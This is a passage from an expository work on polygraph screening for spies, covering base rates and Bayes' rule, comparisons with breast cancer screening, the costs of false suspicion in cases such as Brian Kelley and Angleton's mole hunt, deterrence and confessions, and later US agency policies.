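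Even at the top of that range, ordinary polygraph questions would misclassify many detainees. If 50 of 500 detainees were members, the committee's test would flag 40 members and 72 non-members. But the examiner could also give a *concealed information test* about the layout of a training camp, which interrogators knew and few outsiders did. The examiner reads out several plausible answers, and someone who recognises the right one should react to it more strongly than to the rest.

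This kind of test handles anxiety better, because a frightened outsider has no reason to react more to the right answer than to the wrong ones. If five answers look equally plausible to him, he would react most to the right one about a fifth of the time, and the chance of his doing so on four separate questions is 1 in 625. The four questions work like four tests in series whose errors are close to independent. If a member reacted most to the right answer 80 percent of the time, he would do so on all four questions 41 percent of the time. The examiner would then flag about 20 of the 50 members and probably none or one of the 450 others.

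The figures hold only if outsiders don't know the answers. A detainee who had heard other prisoners describe the camp could fail the test without ever having been there. The committee also warned that translation and cultural differences might make polygraph results harder to interpret for these detainees than for Americans.

The committee's other example was the anthrax attacks that killed several Americans in the autumn of 2001. Investigators could question people with access to anthrax at US biological weapons facilities about the specific knowledge needed to make the grade used in the attacks. An agency screening its own staff usually can't use such questions, because loyal employees also know the secrets a spy might be selling.

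### Why a mammogram can afford to be wrong

Breast cancer screening also looks for a rare condition, yet health services consider it worthwhile. *A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with other Screening and Diagnostic Tools*, published in the journal *Polygraph* in 2003, likens polygraph screening to routine mammograms, and polygraph tests about a specific incident to the diagnostic tests that doctors use when they already suspect a disease.

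In England, 68,664 women were referred for further checks after screening in the year to March 2024, and 16,677 of them had cancer, according to NHS England's *Record breast screening level as NHS campaign urges millions more* (2025). That is about three false alarms for each cancer found, compared with 200 for each spy in the committee's polygraph example.

Part of the difference comes from the base rate. Screening found cancer in 9 of every 1,000 women in 2024–25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), while the committee assumed 1 spy per 1,000 employees. This accounts for roughly a ninefold difference in false alarms per true case. The remaining factor of about seven comes from the accuracy of mammography and the threshold that English radiologists use.

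American radiologists call back more women. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) covers 458,175 screening examinations with three-dimensional mammography. Of these, 8.3 percent led to a recall and 0.58 percent found cancer, so only about one recalled woman in 14 had the disease. The examinations detected 87 percent of cancers, and 92 percent of examinations on women without cancer gave a normal result.

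Doctors give recalled women further tests before treating any of them for cancer, which makes a false alarm rate of 13 to 1 less worrying. The British *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* calls this sequence of tests "triple assessment". A recalled woman usually has more mammograms and an ultrasound, then a clinical examination, and, if doctors still suspect cancer, a needle biopsy, in which they remove a little tissue and examine it under a microscope.

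Each stage raises the base rate for the next. Fewer than 1 in 100 women at screening have cancer, compared with about 1 in 14 of those recalled and roughly 1 in 3 of those who have a biopsy. The biopsy figure comes from *National performance benchmarks for modern diagnostic digital mammography*, which reports that 30.4 percent of biopsies after diagnostic mammography found cancer in American data from 2007 to 2013. It is not an exact continuation of the recall figures, because diagnostic mammography also includes women who came in with symptoms.

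Surgery that turns out to be unnecessary is rarer still. HSCNI's *Breast Screening Programme Annual Report 2023-2024* (2026), which covers Northern Ireland, gives a benign biopsy rate of 0.57 per 1,000 women at their first screening and 0.16 per 1,000 at later ones. These rates are so low that they probably cover only surgical biopsies, not needle biopsies. The programme referred 5.1 percent of women for assessment after a first screening and 2.1 percent after a later one, so assessment seems to settle most cases without an operation.

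A biopsy makes a good second test because it is more accurate than a mammogram and examines cells rather than an X-ray image. A harmless lump may look like a tumour on every X-ray, but its cells look different under a microscope. The *Final Recommendation Statement* of the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommends a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74 and stresses that the benefit depends on proper follow-up of abnormal results, including biopsies where doctors advise them.

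Breast screening leads to some unnecessary treatment even when a biopsy follows the mammogram. HSCNI reports that for every death breast screening prevents in the UK, doctors treat three women for a cancer that would never have threatened their lives. A biopsy that finds cancer cannot always show whether the cancer would have done any harm.

### The missing second test

Fienberg's committee could find no follow-up test for the polygraph equivalent to a biopsy. No available test was known to be more accurate, and a second polygraph measures the same bodily reactions even if the questions are different. All an agency could do with someone who failed was investigate them.

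An investigation is far more expensive than a biopsy. If the agency set the polygraph's threshold loosely, as doctors do with a first test, it would have 1,606 people to investigate. The committee thought an independent test between the polygraph and the investigation would reduce that number, if such a test existed. It found no research on whether the polygraph works better early or late in a sequence of tests.

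An investigation can find evidence of spying that a polygraph cannot, such as an unexplained bank deposit, a secret meeting or copied files. Any of these can be much stronger evidence than a reaction to a question. An investigation can also explain why a loyal person reacted. For example, an employee may remember once carrying a badly wrapped report outside, and investigators can check whether his story is true.

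But a loyal person cannot produce evidence that they never spied. A doctor knows which lump to sample, while an investigator knows only that someone reacted to a broad question about, say, passing secrets to a foreign government. There may be no particular date, document or contact to check. If the investigation finds nothing, the person may be loyal or a spy who left no traces.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone cleared by an investigation is a spy. Suppose investigators find proof against half of the spies they look into and never wrongly accuse anyone. They catch 4 of the 8 spies who failed the polygraph. The other 4 are among the 1,602 people cleared, so about 1 in 400 of the cleared employees is a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the whole agency before the test. On this evidence, someone who has failed a polygraph and then passed a thorough investigation is still more likely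 to be a spy than a colleague who has been neither tested nor investigated.

A failed test multiplies the odds that a person is a spy by 5, so a clean investigation has to divide them by 5 to bring that person back to 1 in 1,000. To do that, the investigation would have to find proof against 80 percent of spies. At the friendly threshold, where a fail multiplies the odds by about 51, it would have to find proof against 98 percent.

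The Energy Department cleared nearly everyone it investigated after a failed test, except those who had confessed. We would expect this if nearly all of them were loyal, but investigators who cleared people without reviewing their files would produce almost the same record. The agency could tell the two cases apart only if it later learned from another source which of the people it had cleared were spies.

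## What false suspicion costs

The rule for setting a threshold counts each loyal employee who fails the screening as one unit of harm and each missed spy as some larger number of units. The actual harm from failing a loyal employee depends on who the employee is, how long the agency takes to clear them and what work goes undone in the meantime.

### Who pays

In its appendix on policy analysis, Fienberg's committee compared a job applicant who wrongly fails screening with an employee who does. The applicant feels bad and has to look for another job, while the government hires someone a little less qualified and loses little unless the job requires very specialised skills. The employee has more to lose, because national security jobs depend on knowledge that people can learn only on the job. That knowledge goes to waste while the agency keeps a loyal employee in limbo, and the employee may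 have to settle for a worse job elsewhere. The agency has to train a replacement, whose inexperience could damage national security.

According to the appendix, a formal analysis of screening would have to count costs to society as a whole. An agency that counted only its own costs would leave out nearly everything a rejected applicant loses.

Even employees who never fail a screening test may work less well, and some may resign, because they know a routine test could put them under suspicion of disloyalty. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by people who worked on the committee's study, warns that agencies can lose skilled staff who fear a false result as well as those who receive one.

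How reasonable that fear is depends on the threshold. Suppose an agency tests everyone every five years, so a loyal employee takes six tests in a 30-year career. At the committee's suspicious threshold, where 16 percent of loyal people fail each test, the employee has a 65 percent chance of failing at least once. At the friendly threshold, the chance is about 2 percent. Both figures assume that the six results are independent. If the same anxious people tend to fail each time, fewer employees will ever fail, but those who do could spend much of their careers under suspicion.

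The Hamre commission cited "severe morale problems" among its reasons for cutting back polygraph screening at the Energy Department's laboratories. It also warned, as Fienberg's committee noted, that using the polygraph as a simplistic screening device would "eventually undermine the very goal of good security".

### The CIA's unresolved cases

After the arrest of Aldrich Ames in 1994, the CIA tightened its polygraph programme and looked harder at employees who reacted strongly to the test. It soon had several hundred unresolved cases, which it referred to its counterintelligence staff and eventually to the FBI. Some cases stayed open for years and delayed the officers' assignments and promotions. Colleagues called these officers "ghosts". The Webster commission described their situation as "practical suspension" and reported "a devastating effect on morale", according to Fienberg's committee.

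The CIA eventually closed all but a few of the cases as unrelated to counterintelligence. Closing a case doesn't prove that the officer was loyal. But even if all the remaining few had been spies, the agency would have held up the careers of hundreds of people against whom it found nothing.

Mark Hulkhower, who prosecuted Ames, said in Time's *Webster Unabridged* that routine polygraphs create "a class of untouchables", honourable people whose careers stop because of a machine.

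The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI took an average of 357 days to investigate and decide on an employee's unresolved polygraph result, according to HSToday. At that pace, the 1,606 people who fail at the committee's suspicious threshold would be under suspicion for a combined 1,570 years, and eight of them would be spies. At the friendly threshold, the combined total would be 40 years for 41 people, two of them spies. The 1,570-year figure is probably too low, because a longer queue would make everyone wait longer.

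### The wrong suspect

In the 1990s the FBI was looking for a spy for Russia who had reportedly done more damage than Ames. The spy was one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, but the bureau decided early that the spy worked at the CIA. It then spent years investigating a loyal CIA officer, as the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) recounts. CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* identifies the officer as Brian Kelley, one of the agency's best spy-catchers.

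Kelley had broken the case of Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow, but someone warned the Russians and the case collapsed. Kelley told CBS News that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the case, and that investigators ruled out everyone but him. This kind of elimination works only if the list includes the guilty person, and Hanssen was not on it.

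In 1993 a joint CIA-FBI team trying to explain the loss of many Soviet sources also listed only CIA employees, naming 40 who had had access to the operations concerned. The list included Ames but not Hanssen, an FBI employee who had betrayed many of the same sources.

The FBI secretly searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and watched him around the clock. It also gave him a polygraph test on a pretext, and he passed. According to his lawyer, John Moustakas, the investigators concluded that Kelley was "the perfect spy" and could beat the test. They then sent an agent posing as a Russian to offer him a passport and a way out of the country. Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning, and his lawyer says the investigators took this, too, as a sign of how good a spy he was.

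If that account is right, the investigators broke Bayes' rule. If a fail would have raised the odds that Kelley was a spy, a pass had to lower them, because opposite results can't both be evidence for the same conclusion. Even if a spy with Kelley's professional skills would always pass, at least 84 percent of loyal people would pass too, so a pass would multiply the odds of spying by at most 1/0.84, or 1.19. On the same assumption, a fail would have proved Kelley innocent, which the investigators would hardly have accepted.

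In August 1999 the investigators confronted Kelley. Their evidence included a hand-drawn map of a park where Russian agents had operated. They thought it showed where he left documents, but it showed his jogging routes. They told him he might face a capital charge, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011). They also told his family and colleagues, including his daughter, who worked at the CIA, that he was a Russian agent. The CIA suspended him with pay for about a year and a half according to CBS News, or 21 months according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*.

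While the FBI pursued Kelley, it did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. In the spring of 1999 Hanssen found records of the investigation on the bureau's computer system and learned the CIA suspect's name within a day. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, this discovery was one of two reasons he went back to spying that year, after a gap of several years. He wanted to warn the Russians and "save" the suspect, and he also needed money. Over the next year and a half he gave the Russians the names of several people under investigation for espionage, along with information about two of the FBI's sources in Russian intelligence.

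The FBI discovered that it had wrongly suspected Kelley when it bought a Russian intelligence file containing a recording of the spy talking to his handler. By CBS News' account, some investigators insisted that Kelley must have used an intermediary, until someone recognised Hanssen's voice. Eight of the roughly 25 investigators on the case had believed Kelley was telling the truth.

David Szady, who ran the investigation, defended it by saying that the leads had pointed to the CIA and that the bureau couldn't do a full financial analysis of every employee. The inspector general partly agreed, finding the initial choice of suspect understandable given what the FBI knew. But the team kept to its theory even after an extensive investigation had failed to produce conclusive evidence. The bureau then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented Kelley as a major spy, although several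 senior managers doubted it.

Worry about false suspicion had also shaped the FBI's security. After Ames's arrest, managers in its National Security Division asked for random polygraph tests of staff, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because of false positives. Sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Polygraph Policy at Issue in Spy Case* also mentioned expense and morale. Hanssen never took a polygraph test in his 25 years at the bureau. Fienberg's committee thought he would probably have passed, so the refusal may have done less harm than it seems.

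### Angleton's search for a mole

Three decades before the Kelley case, the CIA damaged many of its own officers' careers in a search that found no spy. James Angleton, its head of counterintelligence, became convinced that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the agency at high levels, according to *A Fixation on Moles* (Royden, 2011). In 1962 a Soviet defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, brought several dozen leads pointing to American citizens, some supposedly in the CIA. Angleton's staff investigated the agency's officers through the 1960s, most actively in 1964 and 1965, according to an internal CIA history.

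One clue in the CIA's search for moles was that the spy's name began with K, according to Deseret News' *20-Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering*. If 3 percent of surnames begin with K, that clue would fit about 300 people in an agency of 10,000. Even if exactly one of them had been a spy, each would have had only a 1 in 300 chance of being the spy. David Wise, the journalist whose book on the search is the article's subject, thought there was probably no spy to find.

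The chief suspect was Peter Karlow, a hero of the Second World War, whom Angleton forced to resign in 1963. Karlow was innocent. The CIA apologised more than 25 years later and reportedly paid him close to $500,000, according to The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016).

Angleton had earlier sent another suspect, Richard Kovich, orchids and a congratulatory note for his work with a Soviet source. The CIA bugged Kovich's home and office and found nothing suspicious, but Angleton still blocked his promotion. Kovich left the agency in 1974, according to The New York Sun's *Richard Kovich, 79, CIA Mole Suspect Who Cleared Name*.

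Estimates of how many officers the search harmed vary widely. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *HONETOL*, named after the operation's code name, says Angleton and his colleagues closely investigated 14 officers, found no espionage and ruined their careers. Wise counted more than 120 careers that the search damaged or destroyed. The larger figure probably includes people the agency never investigated closely, since a supervisor can hold back a promotion on suspicion alone.

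The search also virtually halted the CIA's operations against the Soviet Union, its main work at the height of the Cold War, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1992). Suspicion eventually fell on the head of the Soviet division, on CIA director William Colby and on Angleton himself. The article is critical of the search, and it is hard to say how much intelligence the agency would otherwise have collected. But an officer under suspicion can't easily recruit Soviet sources, and colleagues who fear becoming suspects may stop trying.

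### Checking millions of people

In March 1947 President Truman ordered a loyalty check of everyone who worked for the civilian federal government or applied to join it. The FBI checked their names against its files and investigated anyone about whom it found unfavourable information. Loyalty boards then decided these cases.

The programme had covered more than 4 million people when President Eisenhower replaced it in 1953. The boards dismissed or turned away several hundred on loyalty grounds, and several thousand others resigned or withdrew their applications during the process. Published totals vary. A common estimate for 1947 to 1956, which includes Eisenhower's programme, is 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations.

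In 1950 Seth Richardson, who chaired the Loyalty Review Board, told a Senate subcommittee that the programme's roughly 3 million checks had not uncovered a single case of espionage. Yet Soviet telegrams that American codebreakers were reading at the time pointed to officials who had passed on secrets during the war. The boards relied heavily on people's opinions and membership of left-wing organisations, and a spy has good reason to avoid voicing such opinions or joining such organisations. When loyal people resigned, there was no finding for anyone to overturn.

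Germany ran a more selective search after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Several of the attackers had lived as students in Hamburg, and the police wanted to find other "sleepers", terrorists leading ordinary lives while waiting for orders. State police forces collected records from universities, local registration offices and the national register of foreigners. They searched these by computer for men aged 18 to 40 who were or had been students, were Muslim and came from certain countries with mostly Muslim populations.

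In North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, the police received about 5.2 million records, and about 11,000 people fitted the profile. Estimates for the whole country are about 8 million records. The states sent about 32,000 matches to the Federal Criminal Police Office, which compared them with other files to decide whom the police should look at more closely. The search found no sleepers.

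The profile was a more informative test than the committee's hypothetical polygraph. If every sleeper in North Rhine-Westphalia fitted it, a match would have multiplied the odds that a person was a sleeper by about 470, compared with 5 for failing the polygraph at its suspicious threshold. But if the state had ten sleepers, matching millions of records would have left the police with ten sleepers among 11,000 men, about the same base rate as the committee's ten spies among 10,000 employees before any screening.

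In April 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a Moroccan student's challenge to the search. It held that the police may match records in this way only if there is a concrete danger to something as important as the security of the state or a person's life or freedom. The general threat of terrorism since September 2001 was not enough. The court was concerned that the search affected large numbers of people who had given no cause for suspicion, and that it could stigmatise Muslims. Its rule also tends to raise the base rate, since police who know of a specific danger can usually search a smaller group.

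### Whether errors fall evenly

In the German search, every false match was a young Muslim man because the police had chosen that profile. A polygraph examiner uses no such profile, but the test may still produce more errors in some groups than in others.

Fienberg's committee found reasons to expect this in research on stigma, society's low regard for a group. Researchers used blood-pressure cuffs and other sensors to monitor volunteers during demanding tasks. African American volunteers showed larger rises in blood pressure when they took difficult tests in situations where negative stereotypes were likely to matter. The differences tended to appear during the tasks and not at rest, so they might affect responses to relevant questions more than responses to comparison questions.

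The experiments closely resembled polygraph screening, except that nobody asked the volunteers to lie or told them the equipment could detect lies. The committee concluded that reactions like those in the experiments would probably increase false positives among members of stigmatised groups. It had very little direct evidence, because few researchers had tested whether race or gender affects polygraph accuracy.

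Even a small difference in reactions between groups could matter. If the loyal members of one group score a quarter of a standard deviation higher, on average, than other loyal employees, the equal-variance model predicts that about 24 percent of them would fail at the suspicious threshold, compared with 17 percent of the others. Far fewer people would fail at the friendly threshold, but the rates would be about 0.8 and 0.4 percent, so loyal members of the higher-scoring group would be about twice as likely to fail.

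The committee also counted having been suspected of espionage as a stigma, so an employee who has failed one test might react more strongly in the next. Examiners who expect someone to be guilty could add to the problem by treating that person with more hostility. In experiments outside polygraph testing, people's expectations have influenced how others respond, even when nobody intended it. The committee found little research on whether this happens during polygraph tests.

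Screening can also be uneven because agencies don't test everyone who handles the same secrets. Lapham, a member of the Joint Security Commission, which reviewed government security in 1994, noted in a statement attached to its report that the State Department, the White House and the congressional intelligence committees did not use polygraph screening, although many of their staff saw information as sensitive as the CIA's. High-ranking Pentagon officials were largely exempt too. He called this a double standard. Junior intelligence staff faced a risk of false positives that some people with comparable access did not.

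### Protections for people who fail

The simplest protection is a rule that an agency may not punish anyone because of a test result alone. The Joint Security Commission recommended that agencies not disqualify a person for physiological reactions during a polygraph unless the person had admitted something or the agency had tried to resolve the concern independently. The Webster commission later recommended a similar rule for the FBI, which already had such a policy.

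Lapham objected that the Joint Security Commission's version gave little guidance. He imagined two equally good applicants for the same job, one of whom an examiner had judged probably deceptive, and asked whether the agency would have to ignore that opinion if nobody could confirm it.

At the committee's suspicious threshold and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the applicant who failed would have a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 4,200 for the one who passed. The agency would lose nothing by hiring the second applicant and would greatly reduce a small risk. But if it always chose this way, about 200 loyal applicants would lose a job for each spy it kept out. More would lose out in practice, because people who join an agency intending to spy are much rarer than 1 in 1,000.

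Lapham accepted that some deserving people would lose out. He argued that applicants know about the test in advance and consent to it, and that the country's security justifies the risk. The strength of this argument depends on what people would lose by refusing the test, and he acknowledged that serving employees face more pressure than applicants do.

Appeals are a second protection. Chayes wanted anyone refused a security clearance to have a full statement of reasons and a clear right to a lawyer. If the government revoked a clearance and the person disputed the facts, an independent officer would hold an informal hearing, and a separate board could then review the whole case afresh. In 1995 President Clinton issued an order that strengthened appeals and safeguards against discrimination. The Moynihan Commission complained that the order left Eisenhower's 1953 rules in force and so added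 another layer to the system.

The CIA and FBI cases suggest that these protections did not prevent the most common harm, which was delay. A rule against dismissing someone because of a test does not stop an agency from postponing a promotion while it investigates. The person may have nothing to appeal, because nobody has made a decision. In 1992 the CIA set up a board to handle polygraph complaints, but a backlog still followed Ames's arrest. A deadline for investigations would address the delay more directly, although an agency with too many cases might meet it by clearing people without looking closely.

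Compensation can help people whose careers an agency has already damaged. In 1980 Congress passed a provision, later known as the Mole Relief Act, that allowed the CIA to compensate officers whose careers had suffered because of unfounded doubts about their loyalty. Karlow was not paid until 1989, and the money could not restore his career. Compensation also depends on the agency admitting that it was wrong, which is easier when it has found the real spy or concluded that there was none.

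The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from using lie detectors to screen applicants or staff. An employer investigating a theft or similar loss may ask an employee to take a polygraph test, but only if it has reasonable suspicion that the employee was involved. It may not dismiss anyone on the result alone. The law therefore largely confines the polygraph to situations where the base rate of guilt is higher than in routine screening. It makes exceptions for some security firms and drug companies, and it does not cover government agencies, so it does not protect employees of the CIA or the FBI.

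## Deterrence and confessions as reasons to screen

An agency can have reasons to give a polygraph even if nearly everyone who fails it is loyal. A would-be spy may decide against spying, or never apply for the job, because he expects the test to catch him. An employee with something to hide may admit it to the examiner before the test begins. In both cases the agency benefits without having to identify a spy among the people who failed.

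Fienberg's committee called benefits such as deterrence and confessions the polygraph's *utility* and distinguished them from its validity. The committee believed that the polygraph probably had some utility, which might justify screening even where the test's ability to detect betrayers could not.

### How an inaccurate test can pay off

Someone who considers spying weighs the gain against the punishment and how likely he thinks he is to get caught. Fienberg's committee compared the polygraph to a window sticker advertising a burglar alarm that the house doesn't have, which may still deter burglars. People who pose a risk may avoid jobs that require the test, and employees may decide against a serious breach because they could be tested later. A spy who is due for a test may resign, which at least ends the spying.

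Deterrence can justify screening even with a test that can't detect spies. Suppose the agency from earlier, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, gives everyone a test that fails 40 people at random. Count a false suspicion as one unit of harm and a missed spy as 260. Almost all of the 40 will be loyal, so the test does about 40 units of harm, while each spy it deters prevents 260. The test does more good than harm if it deters more than one spy in 65.

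The rarity of spies weakens this argument too. If the agency would have 1 spy per 28,000 employees without the worthless test, the test would have to deter 43 percent of spies to break even. The calculation also leaves out the price of the tests and the loss of good staff who would rather not take them. But spies may be rare partly because agencies screen for them, and nobody knows how many there would be without the tests.

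### What people have to believe

Deterrence works best if people think the test will probably expose a lie and that failing it has serious consequences. Even people who doubt the test may behave carefully if they expect officials to act on the result.

Friendly thresholds, which few people fail, could weaken deterrence. Fienberg's committee thought a lenient programme could still deter as long as people were unsure how lenient it was, but that the effect would be much weaker if everyone knew that nobody failed. An agency can preserve some uncertainty by sending a fair number of people for further tests and then clearing almost all of them, though this causes loyal staff extra worry.

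Polygraph screening was hard to make work at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2000 a panel convened by the House intelligence committee called the polygraph an essential part of counterintelligence, but found that many laboratory staff had a "very negative" attitude to it. Scientists were used to precise and reliable techniques, and many doubted that the polygraph was useful.

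Belief in the polygraph can also do harm. Fienberg's committee thought that false faith in the test among potential spies might help an agency, but it worried more about the same faith among security officials. The two groups overlap because the officials take the test themselves. The committee also expected that evidence of the test's low accuracy would eventually make it less useful, so its own study may have reduced the polygraph's usefulness a little.

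### Evidence that the test deters

The committee heard many anecdotes about deterrence. The best known concerned John Walker, a retired naval officer who pleaded guilty in 1985 to spying for the Soviet Union. According to the story, his handlers told him to wait until he reached the highest position that did not require a polygraph test, spy from there, refuse any promotion that would require one, and retire if the navy insisted.

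If the story is true, Soviet intelligence took the test seriously and the test kept Walker out of some sensitive posts. It did not keep him from spying. Aldrich Ames spied for nearly nine years while working at the CIA, which did test its staff. Cases like these can't show how often deterrence works, because known spies are people who weren't deterred, and a person who gives up the idea of spying leaves no record.

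Fienberg's committee found no direct scientific research on whether polygraph testing deters anyone in any setting. The closest evidence came from other kinds of surveillance. Drivers slow down when police use radar often and unpredictably, and drug use in the US armed services fell when they introduced frequent random drug tests. The committee inferred from this that random polygraph tests probably deter more than tests at fixed intervals.

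The comparison with drug testing has limits. A drug test checks for a chemical in the body, and in a large force many users will fail it, so their colleagues see that it works. Polygraph screening rarely exposes a spy, so employees seldom see it work.

In 2006 the National Science Foundation and the White House science office reported on workshops about security evaluations, which Congress had funded with $500,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, the workshops concluded that the polygraph has "preventative value as a deterrent". The account of the findings cites no experiment on spies to support this judgment. The workshops also concluded that better data on real security breaches would help researchers design and test new methods.

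### Why people confess to a machine

There is better evidence that a supposed lie detector makes people more honest. In a method called the *bogus pipeline*, psychologists attach people to an impressive machine that does nothing, tell them it detects lies, and ask embarrassing questions.

In a 1978 experiment that Fienberg's committee describes, researchers secretly gave students advance information about how to answer a classroom test. Of the 20 students attached to a fake lie detector, 13 later admitted this, compared with 1 of the 20 who were not attached to it. The groups were small and the students had little to lose, but the difference is large.

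In the interview before a polygraph test, examiners press people to disclose anything that might bother them so that they will pass. The Defense Department reported in 2000 that every employee who disclosed significant information in its counterintelligence tests had been through earlier interviews and investigations that missed it. In most cases, they disclosed it in discussion with the examiner.

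Prompting people to make admissions is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence that the test is accurate, since a machine that wasn't working could prompt them too. The only admissions that clearly support the test are those people make afterwards, when the examiner questions them about a reaction that correctly indicated a lie. Even then, someone who reacted to a question about leaks may admit to an undeclared foreign contact instead. The agencies did not record when in the examination people made their admissions, so nobody could count the ones that supported the test.

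The committee suggested a fairer experiment, in which some people would take a real polygraph test while others took one whose charts secretly came from someone else. If both groups confessed equally often, the readings would have contributed nothing to the confessions. The committee found no study that had tried this.

Confessions can also be false. In a 1991 study, 17 percent of people admitted to a minor theft they had not committed after a fake polygraph appeared to show that they reacted strongly to a question about it. Far fewer people would falsely admit to spying. But if only 1 percent of the 1,598 loyal employees who fail at the suspicious threshold did so, the agency would get 16 false confessions and at most 8 true ones, from the 8 spies who fail.

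### What job applicants admit

The largest published numbers come from job applicants. Between 1994 and 2001 the FBI gave about 27,000 polygraph tests to applicants and judged more than 5,800 of them deceptive, according to figures it gave Fienberg's committee. Almost 4,000 of these made admissions, about 2,300 to something that disqualified them and about 1,700 to something they had left out of their applications. The other 1,800 or so admitted nothing, and examiners failed some of them for apparently trying to beat the test.

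A 2010 law requires every applicant for a law enforcement post at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to take a polygraph test. According to *CBP Spends Millions Conducting Polygraph Examinations on Unsuitable Applicants* (2017), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG), the agency tested 32,847 applicants in the 2013 to 2016 fiscal years. The tests cost about $72.3 million, or $2,200 each. In a sample of 380 tests, 71 applicants (19 percent) had made disqualifying admissions in the interview beforehand.

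Applicants admitted to using illegal drugs, smuggling drugs and trafficking people, or to having close relationships with people who did. One admitted taking part in a gang rape, and the examiner continued the examination for five hours. According to the agency's data, about 2,300 applicants completed the examination after admitting something that disqualified them, and those examinations cost about $5.1 million.

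DHS OIG recommended an ordinary interview well before the polygraph, as some other agencies already required. The agency's own 2015 assessment had proposed holding the interview about three weeks before the test. The agency agreed this was best practice but wanted nearly 18 months to study whether it was feasible.

An interview without the polygraph would show part of what the machine contributes. If applicants admitted just as much, the agency could get most of the benefit for less money. The bogus pipeline experiments suggest they would admit less, although an applicant who knows that a polygraph test is coming already has some reason to be frank. In an earlier report, GAO, Congress's auditor, had recommended that the agency record which sources of information showed that an applicant was unsuitable. Without such records, nobody can tell how many unsuitable applicants a background check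 would have caught anyway.

The pass rate also depends on what the agency counts as disqualifying, so it can change even if applicants' loyalty does not. GAO's *Efforts to Improve Recruitment, Hiring, and Retention of Law Enforcement Personnel* (2024) found that pass rates generally improved after the agency relaxed its rules on past marijuana use and made other changes to the test. According to FEDmanager's *CBP Still Not Meeting Hiring Goals Despite Changes*, the rate rose from 25 to 40 percent once the agency considered marijuana use only in the past 90 days instead of the past two years.

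### Why these admissions say little about spies

The admissions are directly useful to the border agency. Someone who has smuggled drugs is an obvious risk in a job that involves catching smugglers. And if about one applicant in five has something disqualifying to admit, the agency does not face the low base rate that makes spies hard to find.

An agency looking for future spies would need to know that people who admit to acts such as drug use are more likely to spy. Fienberg's committee found no plausible theory, let alone evidence, connecting such acts with later ones of a different kind, such as revealing secrets. Most spies turn only after they have joined, so very few have anything relevant to admit when they apply. The few who apply in order to spy have the strongest reason to say nothing, and a foreign intelligence service may have coached them.

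Honest admissions can also count against the people who make them. Brian O'Neill, the former CIA officer who wrote about the Pentagon's tests in Hindustan Times, once oversaw the vetting of new staff. He recalls strong applicants who, after an examiner mentioned an anomaly in their charts, volunteered minor security lapses or casual drug use from decades earlier. None of it disqualified them, but it changed how officials judged their trustworthiness. An applicant who kept quiet about the same things, and whose chart looked normal, would have kept a clean record.

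Collecting small admissions may still prevent some spying, because a foreign service can't blackmail an employee with a secret the employer already knows. None of the figures on admissions measure this effect.

### What the Energy Department did

When the Energy Department began screening in 1999, it said the tests would deter leaks and give early warning of them, let it grant interim clearances quickly, and give employees under suspicion a fast way to resolve their cases, according to the Congressional Research Service. Only the deterrence rationale could be unaffected by the committee's findings, because the other purposes depend on informative results and a pass at a friendly threshold is nearly worthless as evidence.

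In April 2003, after the committee's report, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed keeping the screening programme, which could have covered more than 20,000 people. He argued that this was consistent with the committee's advice, because the department used the test alongside other information and treated a failure only as a reason to investigate. Senator Jeff Bingaman objected that relying on such an inaccurate method could create false confidence. Senator Pete Domenici called the system an affront.

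In September the department's deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, told Congress he had recommended limiting compulsory screening to people with regular access to the most sensitive information, which would reduce the number affected to about 4,500. He also wanted random tests, and quoted the committee's view that these probably deter more than predictable ones.

The department's 2005 proposal would have made about 6,000 other employees eligible for random polygraph tests, with only a small percentage tested each year. If the department tested 5 percent a year, a spy who stayed for ten years would have a 60 percent chance of never being tested.

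The final rule, in October 2006, ended routine screening. The department would test people when a counterintelligence review suggested suspicious activity, they were going to work with another agency that required a test, it was investigating a specific incident, or they were chosen in the random selection. It expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 employees in 2006–2007 and said the change brought it into line with the committee's advice and the intelligence agencies' practice.

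### Tests for leakers in 2025 and 2026

Polygraph testing remains widespread elsewhere in the US government. GAO counted 30 federal agencies with law enforcement or national security missions that use it. In 2003, Fienberg's committee counted 11 that used it to screen employees, though the two counts may not cover the same uses.

The Trump administration has also used polygraphs to look for people who talk to the press. In 2025 it ordered a wave of tests across the executive branch to expose minor leaks, O'Neill writes in Hindustan Times. The following summer, the Pentagon tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff. Swan, Entous and Haberman report in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that investigators asked whether people had disclosed classified information to journalists and provided information about dwindling munitions stocks.

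CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports, from two unnamed sources, that nobody failed the questions about leaking. This is weak evidence that the leaker was not among the people tested. With the committee's hypothetical test at its suspicious threshold, about 8 of 50 innocent people would fail, and the chance that none would fail is about 1 in 6,000. At the friendly threshold that chance is 82 percent, so the examiners probably used a threshold closer to the friendly one, or cleared people who had reacted at first. A leaker tested at the friendly threshold would have an 80 percent chance of passing. But questions about a known leak are more specific than screening questions, so these tests may have been more accurate than routine ones.

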